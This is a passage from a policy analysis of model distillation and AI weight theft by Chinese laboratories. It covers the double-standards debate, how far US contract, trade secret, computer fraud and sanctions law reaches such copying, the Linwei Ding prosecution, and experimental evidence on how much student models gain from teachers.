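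Lambert relays an argument from the investor Kevin Xu for leaving even the Chinese campaigns alone. Xu suggests that companies that depend on distillation will never learn the techniques they need to take the lead, so cutting them off might make them stronger in the long run. This is speculative. It assumes that these companies are neglecting their own research, but Fedasiuk credits DeepSeek and Moonshot with serious engineering work.

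### The charge of double standards

Several critics point out that the companies complaining about distillation trained on other people's work without asking. In *Allegations of AI distillation spark debate about IP theft*, an NPR report (Ruwitch, 2026), the Georgetown law professor Anupam Chander observes that AI companies have argued that learning from others is "a perfectly fair use" of copyrighted work. Sokhansanj argues that frontier companies have benefited from published research, open-source software and their users' data, and that new rights in model outputs would unfairly let them keep learning from everyone while preventing others from learning from them. Thompson questions who exactly is being wronged.

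The charge of hypocrisy is good evidence about motive. A company that defends its own unlicensed training cannot easily object on principle to others learning from its work, so its complaint looks more like a defence of its business. Still, a developer can be consistent if it objects only to fraud. It may believe that it can train on any text it lawfully obtains and that nobody may use a false identity to obtain text. Anthropic is poorly placed to make this argument, because its settlement over pirated books also concerned how it had obtained them.

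The history of Claude's training data has no bearing on how dangerous a copy would be. If a distilled model helps someone attack a power grid, Anthropic's past use of pirated books does not lessen the harm. Ruwitch reports that Anthropic says it worries Chinese models are improving through distillation and could become dangerous in cybersecurity and biology. To dispute that, critics need evidence about what the models can do.

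### Who gains from weaker rivals

The complaining companies also have a lot of money at stake. OpenAI and Anthropic received more than 60 percent of all venture capital committed to American start-ups in the first half of 2026, according to Axios' *Open-source AI push could create troubles for venture capital* (2026), and the growing popularity of open models threatens the returns on that money. Thompson lists the price per million output tokens as $15 for Kimi K3 and $30 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, although K3 reportedly uses so many more tokens that its price advantage may disappear. Rules that made K3 legally risky would help OpenAI and Anthropic even if they did not improve security.

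The Manhattan Institute brief suggests a way to test how much the companies want protection from Chinese copying. They have asked Congress to shield them from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against threats, including distillation, and they keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear distillation. Under the brief's proposal, any company that accepts the antitrust protection must publish capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after independent risk evaluations. A company that cared mainly about security might accept that condition, though it could also refuse because it sincerely considered open weights unsafe.

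Some of the accusers have not campaigned for broad restrictions. OpenAI and Google signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July that urged policymakers not to "conflate legitimate model-development techniques with misappropriation" and called for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" for unlawful extraction from closed models. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counts 235 companies behind the letter and notes that OpenAI joined late. Anthropic did not sign it. Axios reported in July that OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman told reporters it was too early to tell whether recent Chinese models had learned from GPT, and called distillation "definitely a technical issue".

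The letter's supporters have interests too. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and many of the start-ups build on open weights that others paid to train. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source programmers mostly donate their own time, while training a model also costs a great deal in hardware and energy. If the distillation claims hold, he writes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

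Anthropic's commercial motives are a reason to demand better evidence from it, and to be suspicious when a proposed rule would restrict its American competitors as well as Chinese laboratories. They do not make its claims about the 24,000 fraudulent accounts false. The NSA, CISA and FBI, which don't sell models, reached similar conclusions, although outsiders cannot tell how much the agencies relied on the companies' own data.

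### Scale, deception and a rival state

People who call covert distillation theft reply that it is little like what Musk described. Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, uses the word "theft" in remarks that Just Security quotes. The Chinese campaigns differ from a professor's benchmark in that they involved millions of exchanges, thousands of invented customers and possibly a rival government. But each of these features supports a different conclusion.

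Buying a million answers rather than ten does more harm and shows that the distiller had a serious purpose, but it cannot turn honest, lawful purchases into theft. Deception is wrong in itself, and it distinguishes the campaigns from what Musk admitted, since his reported testimony did not mention false accounts. Sokhansanj and Lambert also condemn the deception, so their disagreement with the advocates of sanctions on this point is mostly about what to call it.

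The administration has not clearly said which distillation it considers theft. Axios interprets its statements to mean that small-scale or authorized distillation is acceptable, but that industrial-scale distillation is theft when it involves fraud, evasion or a breach of a company's terms. Bessent's July threat applied to campaigns that "cross the line into IP theft", but he did not say where that line is. If a large-scale breach of terms is enough, the administration could treat the honest Canadian start-up's distillation as theft.

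The involvement of a rival state is the most serious of the three points, and it has the least to do with theft. Maldonado fears that copied abilities will reach the Chinese military, and that distilled models will lack the safeguards of the American models they were distilled from. Both dangers would remain if a Chinese laboratory bought every answer openly through a foreign subsidiary. A policy that punished only fraud would not cover such a purchase, which is a weakness in Sokhansanj's position until the study he proposes is done. The government could close that gap with an export control that restricts which foreign companies may buy answers from the strongest models. Such a control would not require anyone to own the answers.

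## How far current US law reaches distillation and weight theft

Existing law can fall short in three ways, and a new prohibition would fix only the first. First, existing statutes might not prohibit what the copier did. Second, a statute might prohibit it but require proof that the government doesn't have, such as evidence that the copier intended to help a foreign state. Third, the case might be sound, but the copier might be in Beijing and have no assets in the United States for a court to seize.

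### Contracts, copyright and patents

A provider that sues for breach of contract has to show that a valid agreement existed, that it met its own obligations, that the customer broke a term and that the breach caused a loss. If a customer distills a model in violation of the terms of service, the provider can easily show most of this, and the terms bind even a customer who accepted them under a false name. The loss is harder to show. Distillers often pay for the answers they collect, so the provider would have to argue that it later lost sales to the student model, and then work out how many of those sales it lost because of the copied answers. A laboratory that buys answers from a transfer station may also never have agreed to the terms, because the reseller holds the contract with Anthropic.

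Contract law is less useful against weight theft because a hacker has no agreement with the developer. An employee who steals the weights does have one, but the developer's contract claim is against that employee, not the foreign company that ends up with the files.

A provider that wins a judgment must also collect it. An American court can order the seizure of property in the United States, but to collect from a bank account in Beijing, the provider needs a Chinese court to recognize the judgment. Contract law therefore works best against American and Canadian start-ups, the distillers that concern US policymakers least.

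Copyright protects original expression by a human author. Someone who stole a developer's software along with its weights would infringe the copyright in the code. Whether the weights themselves qualify is unsettled, because a training process, not a person, sets the numbers. Distillers take nothing that copyright protects. A patent covers a specific invention that its owner has disclosed to the public, and distilling a model does not by itself use any patented method. Congress could fill this gap only by creating property rights in a model's answers, which Sokhansanj opposes. Copyright and patent law also apply mainly to acts inside the United States, so neither would do much about a laboratory running a copied model in Shanghai.

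### Trade secrets

Federal law treats information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Two statutes use this definition. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue anyone who acquires the secret by improper means, or who uses it knowing that someone else acquired it that way. The Economic Espionage Act makes the theft a crime under two separate offences.

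| | Theft of trade secrets | Economic espionage |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the defendant must mean to benefit | Anyone other than the owner | A foreign government, or a body or agent acting for one |
| Must the defendant know or intend that the owner will be harmed? | Yes | No |
| Longest prison term per count | 10 years | 15 years |

A closed model's weights fit the definition well. The developer restricts access to the file, and the file is valuable because rivals lack it.

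Covert distillation can meet trade secret law's requirement of improper means, but not its requirement of a secret. The statute counts misrepresentation as an improper means, which covers opening an account in a false name. It excludes reverse engineering, which means studying a lawfully obtained product to learn how it works. A distiller who signs up honestly can claim to be reverse engineering, but one who invents 5,000 customers will have trouble making that claim. Even so, lying to get the model's answers does not make them secret, and misappropriation requires a secret.

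The best precedent for the providers is *Compulife Software Inc. v. Newman*. Compulife kept a private database of life insurance premiums, and anyone could get individual quotes from it free on a website. The defendants used a program to collect an enormous number of quotes. The federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit allowed a trade secret claim to proceed, reasoning that someone who takes enough public quotes may end up with the secret database. Fedasiuk similarly argues that a model's overall behaviour is secret even though each answer is not.

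Sokhansanj regards *Compulife* as the outer limit of trade secret law and thinks mass distillation falls beyond it, because Compulife had a proprietary database to lose and had also accused the defendants of copying its code. The distinction is sound because each quote was an entry from Compulife's database, so the defendants were copying the database itself, piece by piece. A model's weights do not contain its answers as entries, and a distiller who collected a billion answers would still not have the weights. A court could extend *Compulife* to cover a model's abilities, but it would have to decide that an ability is information, which the Eleventh Circuit did not need to consider.

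The claim would be stronger if a distiller had extracted something that the provider hides, such as the model's full reasoning or standing instructions. Sokhansanj mentions a lawsuit that treated jailbreaking, which means wording prompts to defeat a model's restrictions, as trade secret theft. Observers thought that claim highly questionable, and the parties settled before a court ruled on it. If Lambert is right that distillers do extract hidden reasoning, a provider with good logs could bring a better case, though proving the extraction would then be a bigger obstacle than the law itself.

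The September advisory said the Chinese companies extracted "restricted proprietary functionalities and capabilities". Lyngaas's CNN article, *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*, presented this as an accusation of trade secret theft. Agencies can publish such a description without showing that it meets the statute's requirements, but prosecutors would have to identify the secret and prove that the provider had protected it.

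### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

The government has prosecuted an AI company's insider under the Economic Espionage Act, and the case shows how existing law handles ordinary theft. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 to write software for the data centers that train its AI models. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Residing in California Arrested for Theft*, which summarizes the 2024 indictment, he began copying confidential files on 21 May 2022. He pasted their contents into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. This allegedly got them past the software Google used to catch employees sending data out.

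Three weeks after the first upload, the head of a young Chinese technology company wrote to Ding about becoming its chief technology officer. Ding spent the following winter in China, where he took part in meetings to raise money for the company. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was running it without Google's knowledge. According to a document about Zhisuan, the company had experience with Google's computing platform and needed only to "replicate and upgrade it". In December 2023 Ding allegedly had a colleague scan his badge at a Google building to make it look as if he was working in the United States while he was in China. That month he also downloaded the files to his own computer, and less than two weeks later he resigned.

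Ding did not take model weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* lists the designs of Google's AI chips and of the systems built around them, the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer, and a specialized network card. The department put the material at more than 2,000 pages. Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case* reported that the government's figures at a later hearing were 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages.

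Federal agents arrested Ding in Newark, California, in March 2024. The first indictment contained four counts of trade secret theft. In February 2025 a grand jury replaced it with a fourteen-count indictment, which charged one count of theft and one of economic espionage for each of seven categories of secrets. When the trial opened in January 2026, his lawyer argued that the documents did not meet the legal definition of a trade secret and that prosecutors were turning Google's rules for employees into criminal law, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury convicted him on every count after deliberating for three hours.

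The espionage convictions lasted less than seven months. The trial judge, Vince Chhabria, was troubled by the timing of the evidence of intent. Prosecutors had told the jury that Ding stole the secrets between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence that he meant to work with bodies controlled by the Chinese state came from September and October 2023. At a hearing in June, Chhabria called it a "real stretch" to conclude that Ding already had that intention in April 2023. The December download came after he had formed such plans, but prosecutors had not presented it to the jury as a separate theft. Ding's lawyer told the judge that the government could have fixed this at trial with a few sentences.

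On 20 August Chhabria acquitted Ding of all seven espionage counts and upheld his convictions on the seven theft counts, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). In the ruling he called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", as quoted in Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. On 1 September he sentenced Ding to a day less than 12 months in prison, two years of supervised release and more than $189,000 in restitution, according to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years in prison. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage acquittals, and Ding is appealing his convictions.

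This outcome partly supports Fedasiuk. Prosecutors did not need an AI statute to convict an insider who took an AI company's secrets, and an employee who copied a model's weights would face the same theft charge. The espionage counts failed because the evidence did not match the period of the crime, and a new law would not have changed that. But a sentence of under a year, four years after the copying began, is a weak deterrent to someone offered a fortune for a frontier model. Congress could raise the penalties, although the judge could already have imposed a much harsher sentence.

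The ruling matters beyond this case because Washington describes AI theft as a contest with the Chinese state. The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* observes that a commercial recipient in China is not the government of China. DeepSeek and Moonshot are also companies. The September advisory alleged that Beijing was probably aware of their distillation, but to establish espionage a prosecutor would have to prove much more, namely that the copier knew or intended that the Chinese state, or a body it controls or sponsors, would benefit.

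### Prosecuting a company in China

A Chinese company can stay away from an American court, and the Justice Department's longest attempt to try one ended badly in July 2026.

In *United States v. Pangang Group*, prosecutors accused a Chinese state-owned company and three subsidiaries of paying for secrets stolen from the chemical company DuPont about the white pigment titanium dioxide. A California engineer named Walter Liew had recruited DuPont employees and, according to the indictment, signed contracts with the Pangang companies worth about $28 million. A court sentenced Liew to 15 years in prison in 2014. The case against the companies, which began in 2012, took much longer. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that prosecutors struggled to deliver a summons because the court refused to accept delivery to an American affiliate. The federal courts changed the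 delivery rule in 2016. The companies then claimed foreign-state immunity, which an appeals court rejected in 2021 and again in 2025.

The trial finally opened on 7 July 2026. Six days later the government dropped the charges permanently and gave no reason.

The rulings will help in any later case against a Chinese AI laboratory, because prosecutors now have a way to serve a foreign company with no American office, and state ownership alone does not make a company immune. The Economic Espionage Act's definition of "foreign instrumentality" also covers companies that a government sponsors or dominates without owning them, so prosecutors could argue that a heavily subsidized laboratory qualifies. But the government could not finish the *Pangang* case, even though the conduct was easier to prosecute than covert distillation. It involved signed contracts, a convicted middleman in California and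 undisputed secrets.

Both the criminal and civil trade secret provisions cover acts abroad if an act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States. A prompt processed on a computer in Oregon probably qualifies. Even if the accused stayed in China, an indictment would keep them from travelling freely to countries that extradite to the United States.

### Computer fraud and the locked gate

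The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorization or exceeding authorized access. A separate provision covers such access when it is part of a fraud. Victims can also sue, usually by showing losses of at least $5,000 in a year, which may include the cost of investigating. A hacker who breaks into a developer's network and copies the weights plainly violates the act.

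A disloyal employee who copies model weights may not violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence plate database for money. His job gave him access to the database, but not for that purpose. The Supreme Court held that he had not exceeded his authorized access, because the act concerns which parts of a system a person may enter, not why they enter them. By that reasoning, an engineer whose job includes handling a model's weights does not exceed authorized access by copying them for a rival. Trade secret law does cover that engineer, so the decision leaves no gap in the law on weight theft.

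*Van Buren* makes it harder for providers to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act against distillation. Anyone with an email address and a payment card can open an account with many AI services, and a customer who then trains on the answers has misused information that the provider agreed to supply. Sokhansanj concludes that an ordinary breach of the terms generally does not violate the act. The Court left open whether only technical barriers can limit access under the act, or whether contracts and policies can too. Anthropic refuses customers in China both in its terms and by technical means, so a developer in Beijing who uses a foreign internet address to get past the block bypasses a technical barrier as well as breaching the terms.

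Bans strengthen the case further, because once a provider closes a company's accounts, the gate is down and the company can return only by pretending to be someone else. Sokhansanj compares this with *United States v. Cuomo*, in which the Second Circuit appeals court upheld convictions under the act. The defendants had used other people's credentials to get past the identity check on a state website open to the public, then extracted protected records.

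*Cuomo* is a helpful but imperfect comparison, because its defendants impersonated real people to reach those people's records. A distiller that makes up a customer gets a new account of its own, and the answers belong to nobody else. A court could still find that a banned company has no authorization under any name, but that would extend *Cuomo*. The resemblance is much closer if the distiller uses stolen logins.

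Evidence may be the greater obstacle. A prosecutor would have to show that the company behind the new accounts was the one the provider had banned, and that it knew it was unwelcome. If a transfer station opened the accounts, the company could say it bought access without asking how the transfer station got it. Shared payment methods and coordinated timing, which Anthropic used to connect DeepSeek's accounts, could help rebut that defense. But to use this evidence in court, Anthropic would have to hand over the logs it has so far kept private.

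Fedasiuk also relies on the wire fraud statute, which may fit better. The scheme must aim at money or property, and the lie must matter to the victim. A false name that hides a prohibited customer in Beijing seems to be such a lie. The distiller could reply that it paid for what it received and cheated nobody. The Supreme Court weakened that defence in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025), when it upheld the fraud conviction of a contractor who had lied to win work, without requiring proof that he meant to leave the customer poorer. The distiller's better argument is that a model's answers are not the provider's property, an issue that also complicates trade secret claims.

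### Sanctions for trade secret theft

Under PAIPA, the president identifies the people involved and imposes the penalties, so the government does not have to get a defendant into court. The government has used the law at least twice.

The first use, on 24 February 2026, concerned hacking tools stolen from an American company, not AI. According to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026), the State Department sanctioned Sergey Zelenyuk, a Russian, along with his company Operation Zero and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates. Operation Zero deals in ways of breaking into software. Arab News' *US imposes cyber-related sanctions on Russian, UAE individuals and entities* (2026) connects the action to Peter Williams, a former executive of the defence contractor L3Harris, who had pleaded guilty to two counts of trade secret theft.

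The second use grew out of the Ding case. On 19 October 2026, seven weeks after his sentencing, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, the start-up investor MiraclePlus, and three investment entities linked to MiraclePlus. It found that Zhisuan had knowingly engaged in or benefited from significant trade secret theft on or after 5 January 2023, the day PAIPA became law. Although MiraclePlus had not taken any files, the department listed it for giving Zhisuan seed money in return for a stake, which counted as significant support, as EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026) explains.

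These sanctions reached people whom the criminal case could not. The government had failed to prove that Ding meant to help the Chinese state, but PAIPA does not require proof of that intent, and officials decide whether a theft and the threat it poses are significant. The same reasoning would apply to a laboratory that received stolen weights from a hacker and to the investors who knowingly paid for the work.

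The penalties were fairly light. Americans may not invest in the five entities or buy significant amounts of their shares or debt. EconoTimes also reports that the government froze their American assets, but China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) says the Treasury put them on a list for measures that stop short of a freeze. The second account fits the type of list better. MiraclePlus might want American partners, so losing access to them could hurt it. China's commerce ministry called the action "egregious" and promised unspecified "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

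Both times PAIPA was used, an American court had already dealt with the theft, once through a guilty plea and once through a jury verdict. There is no comparable court case for distillation. To sanction Moonshot under PAIPA for distilling Claude, the State Department would have to decide for itself that a model's abilities are a trade secret, which even IAPS calls a "novel interpretation". The law lets officials make that initial judgment, but Moonshot could then challenge it, and an unfavourable ruling might weaken PAIPA in other cases.

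### Emergency powers and the Entity List

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act requires only an emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes wholly or largely from abroad, not a trade secret. The United States has had an emergency order on malicious cyber activity, Executive Order 13694, since 2015, and it could be used against hackers who steal weights. Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* reports that the Treasury used the order against Operation Zero on the same day as the PAIPA sanctions. To punish covert distillation without calling it trade secret theft, a president could write a new order that names the conduct, such as the use of false accounts to extract a model's abilities.

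CNAS also proposes forbidding American companies to answer a laboratory's prompts, but that would be harder to defend in court than freezing the laboratory's property. The act bars the president from regulating the export of "information or informational materials", including publications, films and news feeds. In 2020 federal judges relied on that exemption when they blocked restrictions on the video service TikTok. A laboratory, or an American reseller, could argue that the exemption also covers a model's answers. It is uncertain whether that argument would succeed, because the government could reasonably reply that the Treasury's sanctions rules have traditionally protected only works that already exist, and a model writes its answers on request.

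The "reasonable cause" standard makes the Entity List the easiest existing power to use against distillation or weight theft. Officials can list a laboratory, its resellers or a company that received stolen weights. Under BIS rules, a majority of the agencies on the committee can add a company, but removing one takes a unanimous vote. The unanimity requirement makes it harder to offer a laboratory the relief from penalties that Khawam thinks would persuade it to stop.

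Listed companies can also try to trade through subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but the government then suspended this rule until November 2026. A larger gap, which CNAS describes, is that a listed laboratory might still be free to buy answers from an American model.

### Export controls on weights

For a time, the United States had a rule that applied to model weights themselves. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published worldwide limits on advanced AI chips that included the first export control on model weights. The control covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, a threshold meant for the largest systems. Owners of these models would have needed a licence to send the weights to many countries, including China. Open-weight models were exempt.

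The control never took practical effect. The Commerce Department announced in early 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Reuters' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that the department did not formally rescind the Biden rule until 16 November 2026, when it also tightened the restrictions on chips in foreign data centers. The new rule reportedly covers only chips, so closed weights appear to have lost the one control written specifically for them.

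An export rule mainly restricts a model's owner, who would need permission before putting the model on servers abroad. It can also restrict what the owner shows to foreign employees in the United States, because export law treats that as an export to the employee's home country. A thief would not apply for a licence, but the rule would have given prosecutors an additional charge, with a maximum of 20 years in prison. They would have had to prove that the thief knowingly sent controlled weights abroad, but not that the weights were a trade secret or that a foreign government stood to gain. That would have avoided the weakness in the Ding case. The rule would not have covered distillation, which does not move the weights.

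### One firm and 5,000 false accounts

An invented case shows how these laws work together. A laboratory in Beijing opens 5,000 accounts with an American provider that does not serve China, each with a made-up name and a foreign internet address. It sends 600 prompts through each account and receives 3 million answers, averaging 2,000 tokens each. It pays $90,000 for these 6 billion tokens, at $15 per million. The provider notices the pattern and closes every account. A month later the laboratory returns with 5,000 new names and buys the same amount again.

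The laboratory broke its contract both times. If the provider sued, it would have to admit that it had received $180,000 for the answers and then prove a larger loss. It might win by default, since the laboratory has little reason to appear, but it would have trouble collecting the money. It would recover nothing under copyright or patent law. Under trade secret law, it could point to the false names as improper means, but it probably could not show that the laboratory had taken a secret unless the prompts had drawn out hidden reasoning.

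The two rounds differ under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In the first, the laboratory lied to enter a service open to most of the world. A court might find that using foreign addresses bypassed a real barrier, or that it only breached the terms of service. In the second, the provider had shut the laboratory out, and the laboratory knew it. If the provider's engineers spent more than $5,000 worth of time tracing the accounts, the provider could sue as well as go to the FBI. Either way, the plaintiff or prosecutor would have to prove that the same laboratory ran both sets of accounts. If the court accepts the model's answers as property, wire fraud covers both rounds equally, because the laboratory told the same lie about its identity in each.

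The laboratory's staff would not go to prison while they stayed in China. After the first round, the executive branch could still add the laboratory to the Entity List on the provider's evidence, or freeze any American assets it had under a new emergency order. Neither step would depend on whether the model's answers are trade secrets or whether the laboratory's access was authorized.

If the laboratory had instead paid an engineer at the provider to copy the weights, the engineer could go to prison for trade secret theft, as Ding did. The laboratory would have benefited from the theft of what is clearly a trade secret, so PAIPA would apply to it without any new interpretation, provided that officials found a serious enough threat. If the firm with the 5,000 accounts were in Toronto, the provider could sue it where a judgment could be enforced, and American prosecutors could ask Canada to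 extradite the people responsible.

| Law | Weight theft | Covert distillation | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | Covers employees, not hackers | Covers whoever accepted the terms | Proof of loss, and reach |
| Copyright and patent | Copyright covers stolen code, with weights unsettled | Not covered | Law |
| Trade secret theft, civil and criminal | Covered | Doubtful, because ordinary answers are not secret | Reach for weights, law for distillation |
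| Economic espionage | Covered if meant to benefit a foreign state | Doubtful for the same reason as trade secret theft | Proof of the state link, and reach |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Covers hackers, but often not insiders | Arguable at first, stronger after a ban | Proof of who returned, and reach |
| Wire fraud | Depends on deception | Probably covered if answers are property | Unsettled law, and reach |
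| PAIPA | Covered if the threat is significant | Only under a novel interpretation | Law for distillation |
| Emergency powers act | Covered, with an order already in force for hacking | Asset freezes possible under a new order, bans on answering prompts open to challenge | Unsettled law on answers |
| Entity List | Covers companies that steal or receive weights | Covers distillers and resellers | Law, since a listing does not clearly stop the sale of answers |
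| Export controls on weights | Apparently none specific to weights since November 2026 | Never applied | Law |

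## What distillation adds to Chinese models and to security risks

Some of the government's powers depend on how much damage copying does. PAIPA, for instance, applies only if a theft poses a significant threat to national security or the economy. Whether distillation poses such a threat depends on how much ability a Chinese model gains from American models' answers and how dangerous that extra ability is. Nobody outside the laboratories has measured either one directly.

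### What Chinese documents show

In a report carried by AsiaOne on 17 November 2026, Reuters reporters concluded that distillation in China had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use. Companies had written software to automate it, and specialist workers were preparing material for smaller domestic models. The reporters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, corporate disclosures, recruitment notices and government documents.

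In an April 2025 paper, Alibaba researchers described using OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the material, then trained smaller Qwen models on it. In February 2026, researchers from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and the food-delivery company Meituan described having GPT-4o write plans for teams of AI agents working on programming problems. They used the plans to train a smaller model to organize such work.

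These are narrow skills, and OpenAI had much stronger models than GPT-4o by 2026. The documents show that distillation is common in China, but not how much it contributes to the best Chinese models. They also show that Beijing encourages distillation for a civilian purpose, to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, although the government documents do not tell companies to distill American models.

Reuters' sources also disagreed about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. US Commerce Department officials raised distillation with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. A US official familiar with those talks said the US government believes industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it only one factor, alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design. All three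 spoke anonymously, and Reuters reported no measurements from either side.

### Why exchange counts mislead

DeepSeek makes some of China's strongest models, yet Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to it. In Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert calls that negligible for a model like DeepSeek's and guesses that a small team collected the answers without much of the company knowing. DeepSeek may have needed little help from American models, or it may have relied on OpenAI's and Google's models, which Anthropic's count doesn't cover.

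A count of exchanges also doesn't show how much each one contains. One might produce a single score for a student's answer, and another a worked solution thousands of words long. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), about 800,000 examples, or 4 billion tokens, are enough to distill R1 into a smaller model. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude would make up nearly a fifth of such a set if DeepSeek had kept them all. A single skill can require far fewer examples. *NaturalThoughts* (2025) cites experiments in which 1,000 good worked solutions greatly improved a model's mathematics.

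Large counts can overstate how much distillation adds. Lambert says that most distillation consists of using a strong model to clean and process existing data, which takes many tokens and leaves few worth training on. He adds that researchers have often seen a student model get worse after learning from a particular teacher model.

### What students gain from stronger teachers

Controlled experiments can measure the gain from distillation, although the student models are far smaller than the models in the dispute. *The Distillation Game* used commercial American models as teachers, so it is one of the closest to the real case. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, an open-weight model with 3 billion parameters, on worked solutions from three teachers. For comparison, they trained another copy on only the questions and final answers.

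| Training | GSM8K (school arithmetic problems) | MATH (competition problems) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.76% | 1.01% |
| Questions and final answers only | 3.43% | 11.25% |
| Solutions from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.75% | 12.09% |
| Solutions from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.57% | 16.33% |
| Solutions from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.78% | 14.83% |

The second row is the fairer baseline, since an untrained model may fail only because it does not know how to set out an answer. Compared with that baseline, the teachers' worked solutions in *The Distillation Game* (2026) added about 50 points on the easier test but only 1 to 5 points on the harder one, whose problems were beyond the student's reach.

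The kind of teacher can matter more than its size. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026), a very small model trained to summarize text improved by 18.7 points when it learned from a teacher that reasons step by step, but did not improve significantly with a teacher of the same size that does not reason. This fits Anthropic's account that DeepSeek and Moonshot both targeted Claude's reasoning.

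Stronger teachers usually produce larger gains. In *ForkLeft* (2026), which used teachers from Alibaba's Qwen3 family, one 8-billion-parameter student gained an average of 1.50 percentage points from a teacher with 8 billion parameters and 3.22 from one with 30 billion. The trend had not levelled off at the strongest teacher. The students were diffusion models, which write text differently from GPT or Claude, so the numbers may not apply to models like those. In *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective* (2026), a 72-billion-parameter teacher produced better students than a 14-billion-parameter one when the teachers' own scores differed widely. On some logic puzzles, however, distillation left students worse than before.

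Teachers do not have to be stronger than the student. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) paired a student of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 teachers during pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. Larger and better-trained teachers generally helped more, but some smaller than the student also helped. The experiment used the teachers' full probabilities, which a customer of a closed model cannot see. The result suggests that a Chinese laboratory could get part of the benefit of distillation from its own models or open-weight ones.

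### Where the gains stop

One limit on a student model's performance is its size, meaning the number of parameters it uses for each token. DeepSeek distilled R1 into four Qwen models of different sizes, and Epoch AI reports lower scores for the smaller ones.

| Model | Size | AIME (contest mathematics) | MATH | GPQA (graduate-level science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
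| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Student | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

Even the smallest student kept most of R1's score on MATH, but it kept less than half on the other two tests. Someone who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much distillation transfers.

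*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found a similar limit. The researchers made a teacher by running a small model between 3 and 85 times on each problem and combining the results. More runs nearly always improved the teacher, but a student with 1.7 billion parameters showed no clear benefit from them. It stopped improving after two passes through the data and stayed below the teacher. A student with 4 billion parameters outperformed the teacher. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so size is unlikely to limit Moonshot.

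More data helps with some skills but not others. *The Quest for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) used Gemini's worked solutions to teach an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to solve text problems. The model did best with half the available data and got worse with more. On agentic tasks, in which a model takes a series of actions to reach a goal, extra data from Claude generally kept helping. Anthropic says that Moonshot and MiniMax mainly sought agentic skills, which may explain why they collected so many more answers than DeepSeek.

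A mismatch between teacher and student can eliminate the gain from distillation. In *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026), a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters averaged 7.10 points out of 100 on 172 hard programming problems. The stronger of two large teachers, a Qwen model called Flash, scored 34.99. Fine-tuning the student on Flash's solutions, as someone distilling a closed model would do, left its average nearly unchanged at 6.88, although the number of problems it could sometimes solve rose from 70 to 86. Fine-tuning on solutions from Kimi K3 cut the average to 0.33.

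Ma then tried a method in which the student generates its own attempts and the teacher scores every token. The student's score fell below 4 points with either of the strong teachers. A third teacher, a copy of the student that Ma had improved through reinforcement learning, scored only 14.65 but raised the student to 13.55. Ma found that this teacher rated the student's reasoning as more probable than the stronger teachers did, so its corrections may have been easier for the student to learn from. The method requires the teacher's probabilities, which most customers of a closed model can't get.

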